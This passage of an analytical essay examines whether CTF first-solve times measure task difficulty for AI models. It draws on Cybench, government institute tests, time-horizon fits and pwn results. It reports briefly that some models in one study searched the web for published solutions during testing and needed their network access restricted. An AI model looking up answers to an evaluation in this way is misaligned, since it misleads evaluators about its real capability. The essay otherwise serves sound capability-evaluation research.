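However, the level is wrong. Under these assumptions, the median team would take about 2 hours 20 minutes to solve a challenge with a first solve time of 11 minutes. An evaluator who reads the 11 minutes as the time a typical expert needs would greatly underestimate a model that solves it. Plotting first solve times on the same chart as times from individually tested experts risks the same mistake, because the CTF tasks will look easier than the others.

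The ranking itself can change if the spread differs between challenges. Compare two challenges that 1,000 teams attempt:

| Challenge | Median team | Log standard deviation | Median first solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | 0.8 | 19 minutes |
| B | 2 hours | 0.4 | 33 minutes |

Challenge A could take the median team twice as long as challenge B and still have the shorter first solve time, if A depends on a trick that a few players already know while B needs steady work that nobody can skip. Schneider and colleagues describe write-ups, the solutions that players publish after a competition, as a valuable way to learn new techniques. A player who has read a write-up that explains the trick may need minutes for a challenge that takes others all day.

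The time a solution takes to run, which Irregular lists as one of the distortions, can also change the ranking. If a cryptographic computation takes every team 30 minutes, the first-solve time will be at least 30 minutes, however many teams compete. When an attack depends on chance, the first solve tends to come sooner in a large field, because one of the teams will probably get lucky early. Such attacks are more typical of pwn, so the first-solve time of a pwn challenge may reflect a shorter run than the attack usually needs.

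### Whether fewer teams attempt pwn

Rankings also change if some challenges attract fewer teams than others. Pwn challenges probably do, since they require specialised knowledge and a team without a specialist may not try them. Suppose that a pwn challenge and a web challenge would each take the median team 4 hours, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, but that 1,000 teams attempt the web challenge and only 100 attempt the pwn challenge. The median first solve time would be 19 minutes for the web challenge and 33 minutes for the pwn challenge, so the pwn challenge would look 1.8 times as hard.

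Ranking by first solve time could even reverse the order of difficulty. If the pwn challenge took the median team 3 hours instead of 4, it would be the easier of the two, but its median first solve time would still be 25 minutes, compared with 19 for the other challenge. An AI model that solved both would get more credit for the easier one.

Solve counts are the most widely published evidence on this question, but they can't settle it because they don't show how many teams tried. Counts also vary widely within a category. Among the SEETF challenges that sahuang chose to write about, one reverse engineering challenge had 19 solves and another had one, while the web challenge had 13 and the cryptography challenge had nine. With differences this large within one category, a lower average for pwn could just mean that the pwn challenges were harder that year.

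Records of wrong answers don't help much either. *2023 CTF Statistics* counts a team as having attempted a challenge if it submitted any flag, right or wrong. It reports that 199 teams attempted only one challenge and 199 solved only one, and that the top team attempted 63 challenges and solved 63. Either the organisers repeated the figures by mistake, or hardly anyone submits a wrong flag. The second explanation is plausible for pwn, because a player who fails to break into the server usually has nothing to submit.

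Irregular found that solve counts and first solve times agree closely, but the number of teams attempting each challenge could still bias both measures. A challenge that few teams attempt will tend to have fewer solves and a later first solve, so it will look harder on both.

The bias may be smaller in a real competition, though, because the teams that skip pwn are probably those that would have been slow at it. The 100 teams in the example are instead a random tenth of the field. If all the fastest pwn teams still take part, the first solve time hardly changes. It changes more if those teams are busy with other challenges, as could happen to the team that gave two people responsibility for both pwn and reverse engineering.

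Only a record of which teams opened each challenge would show how attendance differed between challenges. Without one, first-solve times are safest for comparing pwn challenges within a single competition, where the same specialists are likely to attempt most of them. A comparison between pwn and web has to allow for an unknown difference in attendance, which is nearly twofold in the example.

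## Model success plotted against first solve time

The usual way to use first solve times is to plot a model's results against them. Each task is a point, with first solve time on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the share of attempts in which the model found the flag on the vertical axis. If first solve time tracks difficulty for the model, the points are high on the left and low on the right. The drop marks the limit of what the model can do under the test conditions.

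### The cliff at 11 minutes

In the first Cybench results, model success dropped abruptly as first solve time increased. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each task, with 15 steps per attempt. At least one model solved eight of the eleven tasks (73%) with first solve times up to 11 minutes. No model solved any of the 29 tasks with longer first solve times. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5% of the benchmark).

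Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time is a strong indicator of difficulty for AI agents. They also write that most attempts at tasks with first solve times up to 11 minutes succeeded. That is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores in their results table add up to only 31 successes in 88 attempts at these tasks across the eight models, or 35%. The drop in success could also occur anywhere between 11 and 20 minutes, because no task has a first solve time between those two values.

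With subtasks as hints, models solved tasks with longer first solve times. GPT-4o solved one with a time of 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also had three attempts per task and a terminal session that kept its state between commands, solved one with a time of 2 hours 3 minutes. Without hints, the same set-up solved nothing above 11 minutes, so the terminal alone does not explain the gain. The 52-minute task is MOTP, whose time Zhang and colleagues had to infer from an assumed release wave. Five entries in their two main results tables give 52 minutes as the longest first solve time among solved tasks, so all five depend on that assumption.

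No model solved Robust CBC, the hardest task, even when the subtasks hinted at the right kind of attack. The task requires several cryptographic insights, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggled with the insights that also take experts a long time to reach.

### The government tests of late 2024

Within months, the sharp drop in model success moved to longer first solve times. In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute ran Cybench on it and three older models, with ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt. All four models solved tasks with first solve times of 20, 32 and 75 minutes at least once. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of its attempts.

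A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the same kind of test for OpenAI's o1. It succeeded in 34.5% of attempts and solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once in ten tries, or 45%. Grouping the tasks by first solve time shows how the cliff had become a slope:

| First solve time | Tasks | Solved by any of the eight models in the first Cybench test | Solved by o1 at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
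| Up to 11 minutes | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 to 75 minutes | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 78 minutes and longer | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is strong evidence of a limit. The US institute ran each of five models ten times on each of those 16 tasks, and none of the 800 attempts produced a flag.

Within the first two rows, however, first solve time is a poor guide to individual tasks. Delulu, one of the benchmark's two pwn tasks, took the human teams at least an hour longer than GlacierExchange, a web task with a first solve time of 9 minutes. Yet o1 solved Delulu in all ten attempts and GlacierExchange in only four. It also solved a 42-minute cryptography task every time, but never solved any of the four tasks between 43 and 51 minutes. US AISI and UK AISI call first solve time a noisy measure and recommend timing people under controlled conditions.

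Some of the noise comes from how the models were tested. The US institute ran the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both rounds, and on Back to the Past, a web task, it succeeded in four of ten attempts in November and ten of ten in December. This is very unlikely to be luck, since a model with a 40% chance of success would succeed in all ten attempts about once in 10,000 sets of ten. A change in the agent or the task is more plausible, and the institute had adapted its agents before testing o1. Overall averages changed much less, by at most 3.3 percentage points for each of the four models tested in both rounds.

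### Saturation

By late 2025 the best models solved most of the benchmark. The main evidence comes from system cards, in which AI companies describe a model and the tests they ran on it. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports an average success rate of 82% on single attempts, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved all 35 Cybench tasks it attempted, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic's testing infrastructure could not run the other five tasks. Even if those five had the longest first solve times, the 35 would still include a task with a first solve time of 4 hours 4 minutes. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models.

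| Date | Model | Tasks run | Average success per attempt | Longest first solve time among solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 17.5% | 11 min |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 40 | 26.5% | 75 min |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 | 34.5% | 75 min |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 82% | Not reported |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 100% | At least 4 h 4 min |

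The rows differ in more than the model, because Anthropic used its own agent and subset of tasks. It also later found that its grading had marked some correct flags as wrong. In the corrected chart in the Mythos Preview card, Opus 4.5 scores 89% instead of 82%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already scores 100%. The benchmark was therefore saturated a little earlier than the table suggests.

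Anthropic then stopped running Cybench. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, omits the benchmark, as does the June card for Claude Mythos 5, where Anthropic explains that Cybench no longer captures changes in ability. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports five other cyber evaluations. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares models on exploit development and on finding flaws in open-source software, and it doesn't list Cybench among its main cyber tests either.

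Models with the same score on a saturated test can differ greatly in ability. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect scores on Cybench. But Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 70.8% of trials in a later, standardised version of the task. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also looked closer than they were because early comparisons relied on nearly saturated benchmarks.

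### Two ways to summarise the plot

Plots of 40 points are hard to compare across models, so evaluators reduce each plot to one number. The simpler choice is the hardest task solved, which Cybench lists on its leaderboard. This number is easy to understand but depends on a single task.

In the November 2024 test, Delulu was the hardest task solved by each of the four models, although GPT-4o's average success rate was well below the others'. Three of the four solved it only once in ten attempts. With one attempt each, those three would probably not have solved it. More attempts tend to raise the difficulty of the hardest task solved, even when the model doesn't change. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in 30.

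An error in one first solve time can also change which task counts as the hardest a model has solved. If MOTP's true time was 4 hours 52 minutes instead of 52 minutes, it would replace Delulu as the hardest task o1 solved, and o1's limit would nearly quadruple.

The second choice is to fit a curve to all the points. The usual one is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log h − log t)))

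Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon, *h*, is the human time at which the model has a 50% chance of success. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/2.

With natural logarithms, the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^a. If h is 40 minutes and a is 1, the odds on a 10-minute task are 4 to 1, so the model succeeds 80% of the time. On a 160-minute task the odds are 1 to 4, a success rate of 20%. On a plotted curve, the horizon is the time at which the success rate is 50%, here 40 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 10 minutes.

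If a is 2 and h is still 40 minutes, the success rates become 94% and 6%, and the 80% horizon rises to 20 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon but very different reliability on short tasks. A sharp drop in success like the one in the first Cybench results corresponds to a large value of a.

Fitting this curve to o1's success rates on the 40 Cybench tasks gives a horizon h of about 25 minutes and a value of about 1.9 for a. The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. With only 40 tasks, the estimate of h is imprecise, with a rough 95% range of 15 to 43 minutes. The curve also fits some tasks badly. It predicts that o1 would solve Delulu about 11% of the time, but o1 solved it on every attempt.

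The fitted horizon uses every result, so one lucky solve or one wrong first solve time changes it only a little. The fit needs failures as well as successes. If a model solves every task, any very large h fits the data almost perfectly, so there is no finite best value. Mythos Preview's results on Cybench imply that its horizon is long but aren't enough to estimate its length.

The horizon h also depends on whose solve time t measures. If an individual expert needed k times the first solve time on every task, using the expert's time instead would multiply h by k and leave a unchanged. With a k of 5, o1's horizon would rise from 25 minutes to about two hours for the same performance. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, whose difficulty levels follow the SOLVE score, puts easy challenges at under an hour and a half and medium ones at up to four hours. It notes that these very rough figures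 are for one person's work rather than a competition team's first solve.

### Peters's horizons for offensive tasks

Peters (2025), a software engineer working on a hobby project, applied the fitted curve to hacking. The method came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had found that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and Peters wanted to know whether offensive cyber tasks followed a similar trend.

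Cybench alone could not answer this. The study included models going back to 2019, and the oldest would have scored zero on every Cybench task. Peters therefore combined five datasets with human times from half a second to 25 hours:

| Dataset | Content | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Very short security commands and questions, written for the study | Some timed by hand, the rest estimated |
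| NL2Bash | Turning plain requests into shell commands | Estimated with help from an AI model |
| InterCode-CTF | Beginner challenges from picoCTF | Estimated with AI help, using easier Cybench tasks as references |
| NYU CTF Bench | University-level challenges | Estimated with AI help, using Cybench tasks as references |
| Cybench | Professional-level challenges | First solve times, almost all unchanged |

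Peters gave each model one attempt per task, with a limit of 15 tool calls on InterCode-CTF and 25 on each of the other two CTF datasets. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every five months, and an exponential trend fitted the data closely (R² = 0.94).

The curves for individual models fitted acceptably, but OpenAI's small o4-mini unexpectedly came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters checked the logs, found no obvious faults, and considered statistical noise the most likely reason, since o4-mini had solved just a few more tasks in a single run.

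The human times are the weakest part of the study. Peters is not a security professional and relied increasingly on AI models to estimate times as the tasks became longer and more complex. A difficulty rating should be independent of the models under test, but a language model supplied part of this one. Of the three CTF datasets, only Cybench had times from people who had solved the tasks. Peters used those times to calibrate the other two datasets, so any bias in them would affect all three.

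One such bias is that first solve times come from the fastest team rather than a typical expert. Peters's six-minute horizon was about a tenth of the hour that METR had found for software tasks. A reader pointed out that the fastest times in a group are hard to compare with other human times, and Peters agreed that this could contribute significantly to the gap.

The explanation is plausible. In the log-normal example with 1,000 teams, the median team took about 13 times as long as the first solver, which would be more than enough to account for a tenfold difference. But that figure depends on assumed inputs, and the shortest tasks in the study did not come from competitions. Correcting only the CTF times would increase the times at the long end of the scale and leave those at the short end unchanged, so it would change the slope of the curve as well as the horizon.

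The doubling time is more robust than the six-minute figure, because multiplying every human time by the same factor doesn't change it. But extrapolating from it would have badly underestimated later progress. Doubling every five months from six minutes in mid-2025 gives about 24 minutes in April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of its Cybench tasks on every attempt, including at least one with a first solve time of over four hours.

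In a November 2025 update, Peters announced an extension with Jack Payne that would use several runs per task, supplement the CTF tasks with real vulnerabilities, and pay a security expert for time estimates. Peters also noted that all the longer tasks in the first study were CTF challenges, which cover a narrow part of offensive security work.

### Step limits, token budgets and repeated attempts

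Limits on the agent can also explain where a curve falls. In the first Cybench tests, step and token limits held most models to at most 120,000 tokens per task. The agent also kept only its last three steps and the original instructions in memory, so it could lose what it had learned early in a long challenge.

The 11-minute limit was partly a product of the test set-up, as results for OpenAI's o1-preview show. With 15 steps and one attempt, the model solved 10% of the tasks, none with a first solve time above 11 minutes. In the US institute's test a few months later, it averaged 25.8% per attempt, and the hardest task it solved had a first solve time of 75 minutes.

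The step limit probably accounts for much of the difference. US AISI and UK AISI found that counting only successes within 15 messages cut every model's score substantially. The limit can't account for all of the difference, because US AISI had also fixed faults in some tasks and provided extra tools, including one that translates compiled programs back into readable code.

Raising a limit, such as the number of messages, eventually stops improving a given model's score. Cutting the upgraded Sonnet's limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its score by less than 1%, so it had nearly reached its maximum with that agent. But o1 kept solving tasks after the other models had levelled off. A limit that is high enough for one model can be too low for the next, and a plot made under that limit will then understate progress.

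UK AISI draws this conclusion in a 2026 post on computing budgets, where it reports that higher caps change how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the leading models appear to improve. UK AISI has greatly raised its own limits. For a simulated attack on a company network, it gave agents up to 100 million tokens, more than 800 times the maximum for most models in the first Cybench tests.

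Peters's limit of 25 tool calls is near the low end of this range. It may have shortened the measured horizons considerably. o1's horizon, fitted to Cybench results from December 2024, is about 25 minutes, four times what Peters found for better models half a year later. The different mix of datasets could also explain the gap.

Repeated attempts act like a larger budget when a correct flag is easy to recognise. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to solve a Cybench task in one attempt than the older Claude Opus 4.1 was in several. This is strong evidence of progress because the extra attempts favoured the older model. Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds raises o1's score from 34.5% to 45%, and would also lengthen a fitted horizon.

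### Published solutions

Every Cybench task comes from a public competition, and the organisers published the challenges with detailed solutions. A model's training data may include these solutions, which evaluators call contamination. The model can then solve a challenge with a first solve time of ten hours by recalling the trick that took human teams so long to find.

Training data contamination was probably a minor factor in the first Cybench results. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to limit it, and nearly all the successful runs involved tasks released after the model's training data ended. One exception was GPT-4o's solution of MOTP, a 2022 challenge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to judge because its training data ran to April 2024, after all four competitions. The models that later saturated the benchmark are hard to judge for the same reason.

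Zhang and colleagues cite a report by the NYU benchmark's creators that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of their competition. The model scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Different challenges could explain some of that drop, but all of it is hard to explain without contamination.

In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model did slightly worse on challenges UK AISI had developed privately than on public ones. The institute considered this consistent with contamination but highly uncertain, because there were few tasks and the two sets differed in content. It also took the result as some evidence that its broader conclusions did not depend on contamination.

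Models can also look up solutions during the test. Peters caught several searching the web for write-ups and had to restrict their network access. Such searches show up in the logs, but a solution recalled from training data may look like ordinary problem-solving.

Contamination should distort the right-hand side of a plot most, where the long tasks are. A capable model solves the short tasks anyway, so a remembered solution adds little there, but on a long task it can turn certain failure into success. This flattens the curve and lengthens the horizon. Tight budgets have the opposite effect because they stop long attempts first. Peters's study had both problems, with near-certain contamination and few tool calls, and its results cannot show which had the larger effect.

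The same doubt applies to the perfect scores of 2026, since the model may have seen published solutions. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in real software, which it could not have learned from such solutions, so the model is clearly skilled. Researchers would need unpublished challenges with known human times to determine how much of its success on the longest Cybench tasks came from that skill and how much from having seen the answers.

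## What the scale shows about pwn challenges in particular

Most of the evidence behind the Cybench curves comes from tasks outside pwn. Cybench has eight times as many cryptography tasks as pwn tasks, according to the category counts in its appendix.

| Category | Tasks | Shortest first solve time | Longest first solve time | Tasks up to 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | 5 min | 24 h 54 min | 4 |
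| Web | 8 | 6 min | 5 h 30 min | 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | 2 min | 6 h 8 min | 2 |
| Forensics | 4 | 4 min | 1 h 18 min | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 1 h 24 min | 4 h 4 min | 0 |
| Pwn | 2 | 42 min | 1 h 15 min | 0 |

Both pwn tasks are in the middle of the scale. In the first Cybench results, success dropped sharply at 11 minutes, but both pwn tasks had longer times. The US institute's tests of late 2024 found a limit at 75 minutes, but neither pwn task had a time above that. Since neither threshold has pwn tasks on both sides, neither can show where success on pwn begins or ends.

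### Delulu and Network Tools

The table gives successful attempts without hints at Cybench's two pwn tasks.

| Test | Limits | Network Tools (42 min) | Delulu (75 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Cybench test, eight models | 15 steps, one attempt each | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| US institute, November 2024, four models | 100 messages, ten attempts each | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| US institute, December 2024, five models | 100 messages, ten attempts each | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

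Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each task with each of four agent designs. Neither model captured either pwn flag, even with subtasks to guide it.

On Network Tools, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus each completed three of the four subtasks. The last subtask asks for the flag, which none of them found, so they must have answered every question leading up to the exploit and then failed to make it work. All eight models scored zero on Delulu, so at that stage it looked harder, as its longer first solve time would suggest.

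The order reversed when models had more steps and better tools. They solved Delulu but never Network Tools in both the November results from NIST (2024) and the December results from US AISI and UK AISI.

This reversal is only weak evidence against first solve time as a measure of difficulty. The two times differ by less than a factor of two, which luck among the fastest teams could explain, and Delulu's time is only an upper bound. A fault in the test could also explain the 90 failures on Network Tools. Zhang and colleagues supply a working solution for every task and check it automatically, which makes a fault less likely, but the US institute modified the benchmark before using it.

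The UK institute's half of the December test contains a similar oddity. One of its 47 tasks, "my first pwnie", is an introductory pwn challenge, judging by its name, and expert reviewers placed it at the lowest level in the set, "technical non-expert". o1 failed it in all ten attempts, although it always solved a 75-minute pwn task. Each version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded once in ten attempts. The two institutes built their agents separately, which may account for some of the difference between o1's results on the two tasks.

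A Stanford site includes the two Cybench tasks in a grid of Zhang and colleagues' results for eight models on 40 tasks. Each cell shows the fraction of subtasks solved, so a score above zero for Network Tools doesn't mean that the model captured the flag.

### Why two tasks cannot give a pwn curve

The logistic curve has two unknowns, the horizon h and the steepness a. With only two tasks, some curve will therefore pass exactly through both success rates, as long as each lies between 0% and 100%. That leaves no data to test whether the curve is the right shape.

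o1's results are worse than uninformative. It scored 0% at 42 minutes and 100% at 75, so the best-fitting curve slopes upwards and implies that the model does better as tasks get longer. A model that solves neither task could have a horizon anywhere below 42 minutes, and a model that solves both could have one anywhere above 75. More attempts don't help, because they only measure more precisely how a model does on these two tasks.

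The curve for all 40 tasks can't substitute for a pwn curve either. With o1's fitted values, its predicted success rate is far too low for Delulu and, at about 27%, too high for Network Tools.

Category averages have the same weakness. In November 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 10% on the pwn tasks and 27% on the other 38. In December, o1 averaged 50% on pwn and 34% on the rest. Pwn went from looking like a weak spot to looking like a strength entirely because of one task, Delulu.

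A usable pwn curve would need far more tasks. The rough 95% range for o1's horizon on the full benchmark already spans a factor of nearly three. This kind of uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so ten pwn tasks with an equally wide spread of first-solve times would give a range spanning a factor of about eight.

### What the CAI comparison counts as pwn

*CAI* (2025) appears to provide human and agent times for a whole pwn category, which Cybench lacks. The paper, from the robot-security company Alias Robotics, describes an open-source framework for security agents and tests it on 54 exercises from several sources, including Hack The Box and picoCTF. The human time for each exercise is the fastest person's time, which for Hack The Box exercises is first blood. This is close to a first solve time, though the exercises come from very different settings.

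On reverse engineering, the agent took 541 seconds in total, while the fastest people took 418,789 seconds (nearly five days). The agent was slower than the fastest people on pwn, taking 99,368 seconds (27 hours 36 minutes) to their 77,407 (21 hours 30 minutes). The paper concludes that current models may lack the knowledge or reasoning needed for sophisticated binary exploitation.

Its other tables undermine that conclusion, because most of the pwn time comes from Hack The Box "machines". A machine is a complete system that the player enters over a network and takes over in stages. The agent spent 97,414 seconds on eleven machines. It spent only 13,138 seconds in all categories other than pwn, so at least 84,276 seconds of machine time, or 85% of the pwn total, must have been counted as pwn.

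Breaking into a machine doesn't have to involve binary exploitation, which means exploiting a flaw in a compiled program. In the paper's worked example, from the site VulnHub, the agent instead uploads a file through an open file server, cracks a password, and uses a permission error to become administrator.

Judging by the totals, all eleven machines appear to be in the pwn row. Excluding them cuts the agent's pwn time to about 33 minutes and the human time to 5 hours 20 minutes, which makes the agent about ten times as fast as the fastest people instead of 28% slower.

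A single task distorts the reverse engineering comparison even more. First blood on SpookyPass, a task labeled "very easy", came after almost 116 hours, while the agent solved it in 19 seconds. That time makes up 99.7% of the human total. Without it, the agent's advantage falls from 774-fold to 2.4-fold. A very easy task does not take days of work, so few people were probably trying it while the clock ran. The paper notes that players compete much harder on machines than on single challenges.

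A second experiment in the paper is more useful for pwn. It tested several models on 23 challenges, using the same simple agent with a Linux command line as its only tool. Each model had one attempt per challenge and at most 100 interactions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four pwn tasks in 27 minutes, 11 times as fast as people, which puts the human total for those tasks at about five hours.

Four weaker models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, each solved two pwn tasks, and their times and speed ratios imply that people took about 45 minutes in total for the pair. If Claude's four tasks include the same two, the other two took people more than four of those five hours, so at least one took more than two hours.

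Two small Qwen models each solved one pwn task, which had a human time of about 35 minutes. If that task is from the same pair, the other task, which both models failed, took people only about ten minutes. Human time would then have ranked the two tasks in the wrong order of difficulty for the weakest models, as it did with Delulu and Network Tools for stronger ones.

A serious caveat to these estimates is that some of the four tasks may be machines, since the paper's pwn category includes them. The speed ratios also cover only solved tasks, so they don't measure how often models fail on pwn tasks of a given length. The paper's main comparison also used the best combination of model and agent for each challenge, which favours the agent.

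### The range of times with pwn results

Together, the two sources provide human times for about six tasks labelled pwn, apart from the machines.

| Human time | Tasks | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 and 35 min | Two from *CAI*, times estimated | Several models solved both | One attempt, up to 100 interactions |
| 42 min | Network Tools | No success in 90 attempts in late 2024 | 100 messages per attempt |
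| 75 min | Delulu | o1 succeeded in ten of ten attempts | 100 messages per attempt |
| More than 4 h for two tasks together | Two from *CAI*, times estimated | Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved both | One attempt, up to 100 interactions |
| More than about 5 h | None | None | None |

The best-supported conclusion from these data is that a model from December 2024 reliably solved one pwn challenge with a first solve time of at most 75 minutes. Success on pwn tasks that take people several hours is likely, but that conclusion depends on the estimates and labels in *CAI*. Neither source has human times for longer tasks.

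Later perfect scores on Cybench don't raise the limit for pwn, because the longer tasks that Claude Mythos Preview solved are all in other categories.

Expert solve times could fill the gap, but published results combine pwn with other categories. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a UK AISI chart that plots one time horizon per model at 80% reliability, so it wouldn't show if a model were far ahead on web tasks and behind on pwn. The newest points are also highly uncertain, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have saturated the suite.

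### Pwn results without human times

Larger sets of pwn tasks exist, but without human times. *CTFusion* (2026) tested models on the NYU benchmark with three attempts per task. The average success rate was 10.8% on pwn, 18.4% on reverse engineering and 10.3% on cryptography, so pwn was hard for these models but no harder than cryptography. Pwn scores ranged from 5.9% (two successes on 34 tasks) for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent to 17.6% (six successes) for a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. The benchmark's difficulty ratings are points that the challenge authors assigned, so the results can't be placed on a time scale.

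The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, uses 12 private pwn challenges, of which five are easy, five medium and two hard. With ten attempts at each challenge, the four models compared, including Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, solved only one or two, all of them easy. All four have publicly available weights, and such models trail the strongest systems, so the report is too broad in treating the result as a limitation of frontier models in general.

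Results from competitions in 2026 are very different. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) draw on their own experience as players, interviews and published benchmarks. They report that language models solved all but one of the pwn challenges in the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, whose pwn category has a reputation as one of the hardest. The exception was a difficult challenge about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

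Their map of what agents can automate gives a rough idea of the remaining limit in mid-2026:

| Reliably automated | Still hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Most standard challenges about stack and heap memory | The hardest kernel challenges |
| Browser exploitation, to the surprise of many players | Unusual targets with little public material |

This is strong evidence that the low benchmark scores are out of date, but weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. Macaulay and colleagues don't report how many pwn challenges the event had, how much computing the teams used, or how much human players contributed. They mention one team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on model use at another event, far more than most benchmark budgets. They also don't give first solve times for the pwn set, and any times would come from teams that used AI.

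On harder tests, agents still find vulnerabilities much more often than they exploit them. *CyberBinGym* (November 2026) gives agents only the compiled form of real vulnerable programs and has them try to retrieve a secret from a running service. OpenAI's Codex succeeded on 20% of tasks, Claude on 6% and Kimi on none. Their success rates for finding the vulnerability were 64 to 79 percentage points higher.

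A low score on this test doesn't mean an agent would do badly on pwn challenges. A challenge author makes sure the flaw leads to the flag, whereas a flaw in real software may give an attacker too little control. *CyberBinGym* notes that success may require a second bug. Most agents could make the program fail and corrupt its memory, but could not use that to take control of it.

### Why pwn may depart from the general curve

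Several features of pwn challenges could make them harder or easier for an AI model than other challenges with the same human first-solve time. None of the studies isolates the effects of these features. To do so, a study would have to compare pwn challenges with others of equal human time under the same limits.

Models may have trouble working with a live process. A cryptography challenge often needs only a script and some data, while a pwn player has to send input, watch the program react, and keep track of what is in its memory. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that agents did best when they could write and run code, and struggled with tasks that needed many tools and several dependent steps. It also found that some tasks were hard for people but easy for agents, while others were easy for people but hard for agents.

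In *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), agents completed 64% of web tasks on average and 48% of pwn tasks. The paper similarly suggests that this is because websites give visible responses, while in pwn the agent first has to reconstruct the state of memory. But the agents also averaged 48% on miscellaneous tasks, so the gap isn't specific to pwn. Their pwn success rate rose from about 20% in the first run to 60% in the third, which suggests that experience with a task can make up for much of the difficulty.

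Cybench provides a small test of this idea. An agent that runs one command at a time can't easily exchange a series of inputs and outputs with a running program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on other tasks with a continuous terminal session, but it still didn't get a flag on either pwn task, so the lack of a continuous session was not the only obstacle.

Debugging is a related difficulty. A debugger lets the player pause a program and inspect its memory, which shows why an exploit failed. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, one of the main causes of failure was that models guessed instead of checking with debugging tools. Macaulay and colleagues say that early models couldn't operate a debugger interactively, and that this protected pwn challenges until agents learned how. If they are right, part of the gap between pwn and other categories came from the limits of 2024 tools and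 has since closed.

How reliably an exploit works on the organisers' server may matter too, because the program's memory there may be laid out differently from the player's copy, and some exploits need many tries. This could hurt an agent with tight limits. The US institute stopped every command after 180 seconds, which could cut off a correct exploit that needs longer. With looser limits, this could favour the agent, since it can repeat an attack with little effort. This hypothesis has the least evidence, because these studies don't include data on how often a sound exploit failed only on the remote server.

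Published solutions may instead make pwn easier for models. Macaulay and colleagues argue that browser exploitation is among the hardest things human players do, yet models are good at it because browsers attract so much public research. Models also have an advantage on large programs, since reading the code exhausts a person but takes a model little time. Both would give a challenge a long first solve time without making it equally hard for an AI. A model might quickly solve a browser challenge but fail an obscure kernel challenge, even if each took the first team ten hours.

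## Competitions in which people and AI agents were timed together

In 2025, several competitions let AI agents attempt new challenges alongside human teams. Unlike with older benchmarks, models couldn't recall published solutions, and people and agents worked on the same tasks over the same hours. The events also showed that an AI agent can be the first to solve a challenge. By 2026, so many competitors were using AI that first-solve times from ordinary online events had become much less useful as a measure of how long humans take.

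### Two events in March 2025

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran AI tracks at two Hack The Box competitions in March 2025. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They wanted to know whether outside developers competing for $7,500 in prizes could get better performance from AI models than an evaluator's own staff could.

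The first event, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges over 48 hours, all in cryptography and reverse engineering. Petrov and Volkov chose these categories because an agent could solve the challenges on its own machine. That ruled out ordinary pwn challenges, where the flag is on a remote server. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge, including six AI teams that ran seven agents.

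Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges. The best agent, Alias Robotics's CAI, came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov had set the difficulty so that their own simple agent would solve about half the challenges, and that agent solved 14.

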